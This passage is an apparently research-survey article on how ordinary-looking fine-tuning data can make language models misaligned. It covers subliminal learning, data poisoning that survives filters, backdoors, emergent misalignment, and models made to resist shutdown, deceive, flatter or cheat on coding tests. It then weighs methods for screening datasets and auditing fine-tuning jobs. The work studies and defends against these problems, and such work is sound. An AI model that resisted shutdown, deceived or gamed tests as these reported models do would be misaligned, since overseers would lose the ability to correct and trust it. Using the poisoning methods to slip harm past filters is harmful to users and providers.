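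Traits seem to transfer more strongly between models when the data consists of ordinary language. The preference data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method affected models with different architectures, as their account predicts if different models have similar versions of ψ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed this transfer for two more harmful traits, sycophancy and misalignment, which increased in every student model tested.

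*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-poisoning attack that worked across model families and survived all 11 data-level defences tested. But according to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in that data, and people and language models can often identify them by reading it. The attack is therefore strong evidence that filters can fail, but the number sequences are stronger evidence that a trait can pass through data with no visible trace of it.

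## Can ordinary-looking data change a model in ways its readers do not expect?

Yes, and the data can be readable sentences instead of lists of numbers. A model learns what its training examples have in common, so it can learn something that no single example contains. Sometimes a person who read the whole dataset could work out what the model would learn. In other cases, researchers who read the data predicted its effect only slightly better than chance.

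### Facts that no document states

Removing every document that states a dangerous fact may leave hints about it in other documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a missing fact from such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples about five cities with made-up names. One example gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the unknown one, and the team added noise to the distances.

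City 50337 was Paris, but none of the examples included that fact. A single distance from Sydney places a city on a circle around it. A second distance, from another city, usually leaves two candidates, and a third usually identifies the right one. When the team asked the trained models to name the unknown cities, they answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the cities' identities to answer other questions. When asked about the food in each city, they put 57% probability on the right dish, even though the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

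In another task, the models had to combine much weaker evidence. Each example showed one flip of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Heads is only 1.14 times as likely with the 80% coin as with the 70% coin, and telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The trained models were not very accurate when asked about a coin's bias, but the team could use the probabilities they gave to identify the coin used in training for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

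GPT-3.5 learned less from reading the documents than from training on them. With up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt, the model essentially failed at both tasks. The team hadn't tried to optimize this method and didn't let the model reason in writing, so a current model might do far better. Still, the result suggests that any model that checks training data by reading it could miss something that training would teach.

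Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous facts, which would take more complex reasoning from messier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now long out of date, so that judgement may be too. *Deep Ignorance* offers some reassurance, because its filtered models stayed at chance on tests of hazardous biology. Whatever hints remained in their training data were not enough for models of that size to piece the facts together.

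### From bird names to a nineteenth-century persona

A narrow dataset can also change how a model behaves in general. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) described several cases in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. In one, every training example asks for the name of a bird, and the answer is one of 208 American bird names that appeared in an 1838 book and are no longer used. According to a summary by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona when trained on these examples, while the effect on open-weight models was much weaker.

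Clarke and colleagues' own tests support the second part. When they trained two small open-weight models on the outdated names alone and asked them ten general questions, at most 10% of the answers showed the persona. They also found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a strong effect in another, so testing part of a dataset separately can give false reassurance.

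No reasonable content rule would forbid an old name for a bird. An attentive reader might notice that all the names are outdated, but would probably expect the model to learn some outdated names and nothing else.

Betley and colleagues also used biographical details that were each harmless but together fitted one man, Adolf Hitler. Berczi, Kim and colleagues independently ran a similar experiment in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about topics such as birthplace, favourite music and daily habits, none of which identified Hitler on its own. They asked the model for its name, year of birth and other personal details. After two passes through the data, 71% of its answers matched Hitler, and after five passes, 99% did.

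Berczi and colleagues also produced this effect without training, by putting such facts into a prompt for another model, Llama 3.3 70B. About six facts were enough for half of its answers to match. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also got worse. On a scale where 100 is fully acceptable, the average fell from about 92 to 53 for five such questions, and from about 91 to 74 for a broader set of 38.

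A sudden change after a few facts makes sense if each fact multiplies the strength of the evidence. If each fact fits one historical figure in ten and the facts are independent, six of them together would fit only one figure in a million.

Putting the bird names in a prompt had almost no effect, even with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that facts in a prompt have an effect only if they point to a character the model learned well in its original training.

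A provider might catch the biographical dataset by judging the file as a whole, since a capable model that read all 90 answers together would probably recognise their subject at once. A reader could just as easily recognise that the names in the bird dataset are old, but to spot the problem they would also have to predict that training on them would make GPT-4.1 behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

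### Insecure code

The best-known effect of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered it when models they had fine-tuned on code with security flaws became hostile to people in conversations unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result. The effect was particularly strong in GPT-4o, but the most affected open-weight model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. These experiments are weaker evidence against per-item filters than the bird-name results, because each example is visibly flawed and a classifier that recognised security flaws could remove it.

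Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and describes three kinds of explanation. The first is that training strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contained. OpenAI found support for this in GPT-4o, where it identified a pattern of internal activity that it called a "misaligned persona" feature. The second is that the model learns from the intentions the examples imply. Somebody who hides a security flaw in code is probably untrustworthy, but somebody who writes one on request may be teaching a class, which would explain why training on requested flaws did no harm. The third is that the effect comes from the training process itself.

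*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people. It argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from data, and that researchers should study it by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of different texts are. If that is right, providers might be able to predict such effects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) provides some evidence that the spread is regular. It found that how strongly a model shows a trait on the subject of its training data predicts how strongly it shows that trait on another subject, and that this relationship is nearly the same across model families and sizes.

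The effect is hard to measure. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cautions that many answers scored as emergent misalignment do not seem to belong in that category.

### Side effects in commercial models

Developers have found unexpected side effects in their own models too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and to resist adversarial AI agents that try to take advantage of it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8.

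Without the training, Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misbehaviour in a simulated retail business, but it also fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, which made it less successful. Anthropic is working on training that would improve these skills without causing the misbehaviour.

The card doesn't describe the training examples, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have predicted the problem. It seems possible that practice in bargaining with cheats would teach a model to be less honest. The case is therefore good evidence that training a commercial model in a useful skill can have a harmful side effect, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

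Anthropic presents the discovery as an example of its work on how different training environments affect alignment. The card also describes a "training data review", in which Anthropic used an AI model to summarise several hundred thousand records of what Opus 4.8 did during training, and researchers looked through the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour. Such a review can catch misbehaviour that appears during training, but it isn't meant to predict side effects from the content of the data.

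*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which training rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it was using a "nerdy" persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot mentioned goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

Zhao and colleagues studied why some habits spread like this while others stay in the setting where the model learned them. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering four habits and 15 system prompts, and tested each model with other prompts. Habits tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activity close to its normal state. The correlation between distance from that state and how strongly the habit was confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

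The model's earlier training mattered as well. In one experiment, the team trained a model to flatter users under a "playful" system prompt, then measured how often it confirmed wrong answers. It did so 26 percentage points more often with the playful prompt than with other prompts. In a second version, they first used ordinary web text to make the model's playful responses match its normal ones. After the same flattery training, the difference was only 5.6 points. Someone reading the flattery data could not have told how far the habit would spread, because that depended on the earlier training.

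Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalizes a model during training for moving away from a reference persona. It reduced one model's cheating on coding tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its improvement in accuracy.

### Thousands of datasets with side effects

The cases so far came from accidents or from researchers who built datasets by hand. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to collect many more. They cite the Opus 4.7 case as one reason for the work. They say that a dataset caused it and that it was discovered after release, but Anthropic's card gives neither detail.

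The team looked for eight side effects, including acting distressed, resisting shutdown, threatening the user and adopting a nineteenth-century persona. Each dataset contained about 150 prompts and responses. The team measured three properties:

- **Whether the side effect occurred.** They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the dataset and gave it between 75 and 96 test prompts, most of which did not mention the behaviour. Another model scored the responses. A dataset counted only if the average score was clearly above that of the original model and at least three responses showed the behaviour.
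- **How natural the data looked.** A language model compared pairs of datasets and chose the one that looked more like real training data. The team turned these choices into ratings, much like those of chess players.
- **How surprising the effect was.** Three language models read the dataset, and each chose its likely effect from a list of eight. In a separate test, one model wrote down four guesses without seeing a list.

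Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed the first test. The team did not require a minimum score on the other two, so not all of these datasets are natural or surprising. All three models missed the intended effect for about 1,300 of these datasets (20%). If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have missed it 67% of the time, so they could predict many of the effects, but they still missed a large number.

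One dataset that all three missed consists of everyday questions with no connection to distress, but after training on it, the model responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. The dataset's naturalness ratings were similar to those of real training data, while the insecure code from the original research on emergent misalignment scored so low that it often fell outside the range of the team's charts.

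The side effects usually carried over to other models. When the team trained five more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. By comparison, the trait in a list of numbers usually transfers only weakly to a different model. Surprising effects carried over less often. Among datasets whose effects the three models had predicted correctly, 84% affected all five of the other models, compared with 53% of datasets whose effects none of the three had predicted.

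### Could researchers predict the effects?

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets from the collection. Participants saw ten examples from a dataset and could open the rest, then chose one of the eight behaviours. The team excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions. A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made predictions for the same datasets.

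| What counts as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset caused | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The team had planned to count only the intended behaviour as correct, but found after the study that many datasets caused several behaviours. The average dataset caused about four of the eight, so a random guess was right half the time. Resisting shutdown occurred with 67% of the datasets, and someone who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the researchers did.

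GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this. It named the intended behaviour in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". The second row of the table is therefore a better measure of skill. The researchers' 21% is above chance, but they missed the intended effect about four times out of five.

The comparison between people and the model isn't entirely fair. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples in only 35% of trials. The team had also chosen the 64 datasets to vary in how surprising they were to a group of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model's accuracy partly reflects this choice and could be different on a random sample.

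The researchers were more accurate when they were more confident. They found the most natural-looking datasets especially hard. Among datasets that were equally surprising to the models, the researchers' accuracy was 22 points above chance for the least natural-looking and 7 points above chance for the most natural-looking.

The study didn't test a per-item filter, which would have even less information than these readers had. The success of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a model that reads many examples together could catch some side effects in advance. Using a larger model may not be enough, since larger models were not always better at prediction. Ye and colleagues released the collection so that others can develop and test forecasting tools.

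A provider can't use these results to estimate how often an ordinary file has a harmful side effect, because the team searched for datasets with such effects. The effects were often modest, and some did not appear when the team trained on the same data again. All the datasets were synthetic and far smaller than those companies use to train commercial models.

### Fewer refusals after harmless training

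Ye and colleagues suspect that the models resisted shutdown so often because fine-tuning made them more willing to engage with the test prompts. Before fine-tuning, the models often gave a disclaimer or a standard refusal. If the researchers are right, some of the measured effect was the loss of refusals, a simpler side effect that was already known.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the customer doesn't intend this. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* distinguishes weakened refusals from emergent misalignment. A model that refuses less has lost a safeguard, but it hasn't necessarily developed harmful behaviour of its own.

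Ye and colleagues' explanation suggests that the problem persists in more recent models. But that evidence is indirect and comes from small open-weight models, so it provides little information about how easily the leading commercial models lose their refusals.

A provider may not be able to restore refusals just by telling the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt that explicitly told it to refuse such requests, the model still accepted 26% of them. Their training data was openly harmful, though, so a model weakened by harmless data might respond better to such an instruction.

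## What can be seen by examining a whole dataset before training on it?

A provider that examines a whole dataset can find tendencies that are too weak to notice in any single example. It can compare the data with a trusted reference, measure how strongly the data expresses a particular trait, estimate how each example would change the model, or have an AI model read the data and forecast the result. All four have worked in some experiments, but each requires the provider to already have something, such as a suitable reference dataset or the name of the behaviour to look for.

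### Comparing a file with trusted data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly come from the same distribution. One common measure for such a test is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a function that gives any two examples a similarity score, often based on a language model's internal representations of them. Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two trusted examples) + (average similarity of two new examples) − 2 × (average similarity of a trusted example and a new one)

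If the two sets have the same distribution, pairs drawn from different sets are as similar as pairs drawn from the same set, and the result is zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the provider pools the two sets, then repeatedly splits the pool at random and recalculates the value. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a value as high as the original, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

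A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch files that a per-item filter must miss. Suppose half of the answers in the trusted data are "yes" and half are "no", while every answer in a new file is "yes". Each answer in the file is ordinary, so a per-item filter has no reason to reject any of them. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, then MMD² = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the file had the same mix of answers as the trusted data.

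However, most differences are harmless. Suppose the trusted data is 50% cooking, 30% law and 20% programming, and two examples have a similarity of 1 if they share a subject and 0 otherwise.

| New file | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Same mix of subjects, with a harmful trait in the style of the answers | 0 |
| 20% cooking, 30% law, 50% programming | 0.18 |
| Law only | 0.78 |

A law firm's harmless file gets the highest score, while the harmful file gets zero. A more detailed similarity function might detect the harmful trait, but it would also detect the law firm's subject, vocabulary and format. With enough examples, the test would flag almost every customer's file, because almost no customer's data has exactly the same distribution as the reference data.

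The remedy is to compare legal files with other legal files, which requires a trusted collection for every speciality. For the number lists in subliminal learning, a good reference would be lists from the same teacher model without the preference for a favourite animal. A provider that received such a file from a customer would rarely have those lists.

### Data that contains its own reference

Preference datasets largely avoid this problem. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they usually share a subject, and the differences between them are therefore a better guide to what the model will learn.

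Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for these differences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured whether each concept appeared more in the preferred response or the rejected one. Then they compared the average result inside a cluster of similar records with the average outside it, using Welch's two-sample statistic:

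t = (average inside − average outside) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records inside and outside the cluster, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose a concept's average score is 0.10 in a cluster of 1,000 records and 0.02 in the other 100,000, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The difference of 0.08 is tiny compared with the variation between records, but t is about 5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. As a further check, the team kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

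Before a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on Dolci, a public preference dataset, the method predicted the resulting changes in concepts. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version, which looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that some records in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. After training on the dataset, the model complied with harmful requests more often. A good content classifier might have found those records one at a time, but it would have been less likely to find the data's pattern of rewarding flattering answers to people with speculative ideas about physics.

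A major advantage of the method is that nobody has to name a behaviour in advance. But it can find only concepts that the autoencoder represents, and an ordinary fine-tuning file has no rejected responses to use as a reference.

### Spectral signatures

An older method looks for a small group of unusual examples inside a single dataset. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed it for image classifiers with backdoors, meaning that a hidden trigger, such as one coloured pixel, makes the classifier give a wrong label. The method takes the network's internal representation R(x) of every image with a given label, subtracts the average R̄, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. Each image's outlier score is

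τ(x) = ( (R(x) − R̄) · v )²

If the planted images form a group far from the others, v points roughly towards that group, and its members have high scores. The provider removes the highest-scoring images and trains again. In tests with 5,000 images per label, as few as 250 planted images installed a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of test images. After removal and retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

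The smaller the planted group, the further it must be from the rest of the data to guarantee that the method finds it. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the planted share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The required distance is about 11σ for a share of 5% and 24σ for a share of 1%. Smaller distances may also work, since Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

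In its original form, the spectral signature method requires first training a network on the suspect data, so it is not really a check before training. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same first step for models that process code. Training makes the network amplify the trigger. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the images, the signal was too weak. A provider could use the representations of a model that has never seen the data, but nothing in that model's training would have led it to amplify the trigger.

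Small groups of harmless examples can also stand out, such as a few French conversations in an English file. If every example in a file pushes the model slightly in the same direction, there is no unusual group to find, because subtracting the average removes the shift they share.

### Measuring data along a trait

A provider that is worried about a particular trait can ignore most other differences between datasets. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the calculation. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and use a second model to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. Then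 they average the model's internal activity over the words of the remaining answers and subtract:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity with its opposite)

To screen a dataset, the provider runs the model on each example without training it, records the activity h(x), and measures how far that activity points along v. The dataset's score is

(average of h(x) · v/|v| over the dataset) − (the same average over a reference dataset)

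A positive score means the data shows more of the trait than the reference does. Differences perpendicular to v don't affect the score, so a law firm's file should score high for dishonesty only if something about it resembles dishonest text.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores predict the effects of training. They fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, in five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The datasets' scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, measured before training, also rose with the level of wrongness.

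That looks like a successful forecast, but the scores might have reflected only how false the answers were. To test this, the team taught the model 12 false facts in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the fact was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the instructed answers made the trained model more misaligned than the story-based answers did.

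Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged between 76% and 99% of some openly harmful datasets. The persona vectors did better, scoring both kinds of false data higher than matched true data for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two kinds had similar scores on all eight traits tested, so the vectors didn't show which dataset would do more damage. The damage correlated with how much the model still believed the true fact after training, which nobody can measure beforehand.

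Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also report a strong correlation from the 2025 work on persona vectors between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector and how strongly the model then shows the corresponding trait. The movement is measured after training, so a score computed from the data alone has to predict it.

Persona vectors seem fairly stable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them after only 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and could still use those early vectors to strengthen a trait in the finished chat model. However, different ways of prompting for a trait produced vectors that captured different aspects of it, so a vector for "evil" might miss some kinds of evil.

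### Letting the data steer an untrained model

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reversed this procedure. They averaged the model's internal activity at the last token of each training example and added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. If the altered model named pandas as its favourite animal more often, they predicted that training on the data would have the same effect.

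They tested this on datasets that passed checks by people and language models for any connection to the target. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Target | Named before training | Named after training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

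Keyword searches and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets, so the method's two good predictions are impressive. But it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. Training on an ordinary comparison dataset also nearly eliminated answers naming New York, so fine-tuning itself may have had an effect that this method can't simulate.

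The predictions were also tested under favorable conditions. The size of the added multiple matters a great deal, and Wang and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best result. A provider that didn't yet know the outcome might choose a worse value. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, but Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of biased and ordinary data to be harder, which fits the earlier calculation that averaging works badly when few examples carry the signal.

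The method is cheap, at least. Each prediction for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds of computing, while training took between 1,700 and 2,500.

### Scoring an example by its effect on training

Instead of measuring an example's training effect with a separate training run, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate it from gradients. Their score for an example x is

score(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

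L(x) is the model's training loss on the example x, g is any adjustment that the training algorithm makes to the gradient, and S measures how safely the model responds to a harmful request. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to g(∇L(x)), so a positive score means that training on x should make the model less safe.

Suppose a model has two parameters and ∇S is (2, −1). An example whose adjusted gradient is (0.5, 0.1) has a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1, or 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on it would lower S by about 0.009. An example whose adjusted gradient is (−0.2, 0.3) has a score of −0.7, so training on it would raise S.

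For S, Hu and colleagues use the model's raw score for starting its response with "I" minus its raw score for starting with "Sure". Chatbots often begin a refusal with "I cannot" and a harmful answer with "Sure". One harmful request was enough to compute the scores, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the average score from nine other requests. Scoring a whole file takes about as much computing as one pass of training over it.

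The team mixed 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, filtered the mixture, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on what remained. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that the trained model responded to without a standard refusal phrase.

| Harmful examples in the file | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful questions and answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
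| Conversations from tests of an older model | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| "Identity-shift" examples without openly harmful content | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to harm that content classifiers can't detect. The identity-shift examples did far more damage than the conversations in the second row, yet their moderation scores looked the same as those of harmless data. Their GradShield scores, however, were generally higher than those of harmless data.

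GradShield still scores one example at a time, although it sets its threshold from the distribution of scores in the file. It scores the effect of training on each example rather than the example's content. That is a real improvement, but if harm comes from thousands of examples whose individual effects are smaller than the noise, no example will stand out enough to remove. Adding up the scores would preserve those small effects, because the gradient of a whole dataset is the sum of its examples' gradients. Hu and colleagues didn't test that. The estimate would also get less accurate over a long training run, since it uses gradients from before training begins.

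The full procedure first fine-tunes the model on the whole file and tests it, then computes the scores only if the model fails, so it isn't purely a check before training. It also assumes that the safety test is reliable, so it excludes backdoors and encoded text, which can leave a model's behaviour on the test unchanged. The starting model has to be safe as well. When the team computed scores with a model already trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones.

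### Forecasting from a reading of the data

A language model can read the data and look for patterns that nobody has turned into a formula. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works with a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one of the failure modes more common.

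To get the answers, the team fine-tuned the models and asked them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, repeating each question 20 times. Every question has one misaligned option. A failure mode counts as having emerged only if the model chose that option significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than the usual drift from training on harmless facts.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one type of failure in one field, such as overconfident financial forecasts. A GPT-5 monitor had judged that a safety reviewer would not flag any of these examples as unsafe. Six others contain harmless questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from real training data, and most have a known share of bad examples mixed in.

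The team's forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode
- the highest such coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes
- how often the model chose the misaligned option before training

The two coherence scores come from reading the data. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another model reads the report and some of the examples, then scores each failure mode from 0 to 100. A logistic regression turns these two scores and two other inputs into a probability. With all four inputs at their averages, the probability is about 12%. The coherence scores usually rise together, and if both rise by one standard deviation, the probability increases to about 48%.

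Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and on nine datasets, none of which they had used to fit it. Its AUROC was 0.801. Leading language models given a description of the task and 100 training examples scored only 0.48 to 0.65. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted side effects fairly well in the study by Ye and colleagues, where every dataset had a side effect and the model only had to say which one. Predicting whether there will be a noticeable effect at all seems to be harder.

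Much of the forecaster's success comes from knowing which failures are common. The base rate, the first of the four numbers, has an AUROC of 0.713 on its own, which is better than any of the prompted models, even though it uses no information about the dataset. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so it can't help a provider choose between two files. A fairer test compares datasets within one failure mode, and on that test reading the data does help. The AUROC was 0.50 with the base rate alone, 0.70 with the model's earlier behaviour added, and about 0.80 with the coherence scores as well.

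The forecasts are still not accurate enough for a provider to reject files automatically, but a provider could sensibly use them to decide which files to investigate first. On a test set in which the failure emerged in exactly half of the cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, so its false positive rate and miss rate averaged about 30%.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to help a classifier choose which examples to delete. The classifier removed 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation. Models trained on the rest chose fewer misaligned options than models trained on all 1,000, but most of the differences were very small. For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better than deleting the ones the classifier chose.

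The benefit was even less clear in open-ended conversation. The team had another AI model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rate its behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the training conversations and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered ones. The last two are statistically indistinguishable. The training conversations may have contained little harm to remove. When the team replaced 10% of the training data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers after training by 26% in one model and 59% in another, but they measured this only with multiple-choice questions.

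### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the provider needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Trusted data of the same kind | Traits that don't affect the similarity function |
| Preferred against rejected responses | Pairs of responses and a model's internal activity | Concepts that the autoencoder doesn't represent |
| Spectral signatures | A limit on the number of planted examples and, in the original version, a model trained on the data | A slight shift shared by every example |
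| Persona vectors | A named trait, reference data and the model's internal activity | Other traits, and how much harm the data will do |
| Steering with the data's average | Test questions about a named trait and the model's internal activity | Effects of fine-tuning that a fixed shift can't imitate |
| GradShield | A safe starting model, its gradients and a reliable safety test | Backdoors, text in code and harm that the safety test doesn't measure |
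| Alignment forecasting | A named failure mode, results from earlier training runs and the model's answers to test questions | Failure modes outside the list |

A company that offers fine-tuning of its own model has access to its gradients and internal activity. A customer who can only send prompts to that model has no such access, but could still use alignment forecasting or compare datasets using an open-weight model.

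Methods that look for named traits can miss harmful ones that nobody thought to name. Checking a long list of traits is practical, since testing 100 candidate scores instead of one only about doubles the number of examples required. But before the experiment with bird names, few people would have put a nineteenth-century persona on the list. Methods that don't need a named trait find whatever is unusual, and someone still has to decide whether it is harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the highest coherence score might be a warning sign of failures nobody has named, because datasets with a high score tended to cause many failures at once. They haven't yet tested this on failure modes left out of the forecaster's training.

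## What can be seen by training on the data and examining the result?

Training a copy of a model on a dataset and then testing the copy can reveal harm that no single example shows, because training adds up the effects of all the examples. In the earlier illustration of subliminal learning, 10,000 tiny pushes raised the probability of a behaviour from 1% to 36%. Asking the trained model 100 well-chosen questions would make that change obvious, but it is hard to choose the questions without knowing what the model has learned.

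The combined effect of the training examples is sometimes easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first few tokens. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the team converted its average difference into likely words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten.

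The team's explanation is that training amplified whatever all the examples had in common. Mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly removed the traces, so they would probably be fainter in a customer's more varied file. Only one of the 33 models in the study was trained on number lists.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that gives each fine-tuning job a risk score and can examine both the data and the trained model. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt that test to the data, for example by adding a phrase that recurs in the training examples.

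The team audited eight harmful fine-tuned models, trained on the datasets that had mostly passed OpenAI's moderation, and five harmless ones. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total.

| Tools | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Detection at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
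| Reading the data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and questioning | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, questioning and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test did poorly because several of the harmful models misbehave only when a request has a particular form. The training data contains clues to that form, and an agent can test on the trained model whether those clues matter. An agent with access to both could find harm that it would miss with either alone.

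When it had all the tools, the agent caught every attack at least once. The summary tool helped it find the dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. The hardest model to catch was trained on number sequences from a badly behaved teacher model. When the agent did flag this model, it was often because the agent had tried the instruction to reply only with numbers as a possible jailbreak and got harmful answers. This result is useful, but it came from the wording of the prompts rather than anything the agent found in the numbers.

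### Why more tools sometimes made detection worse

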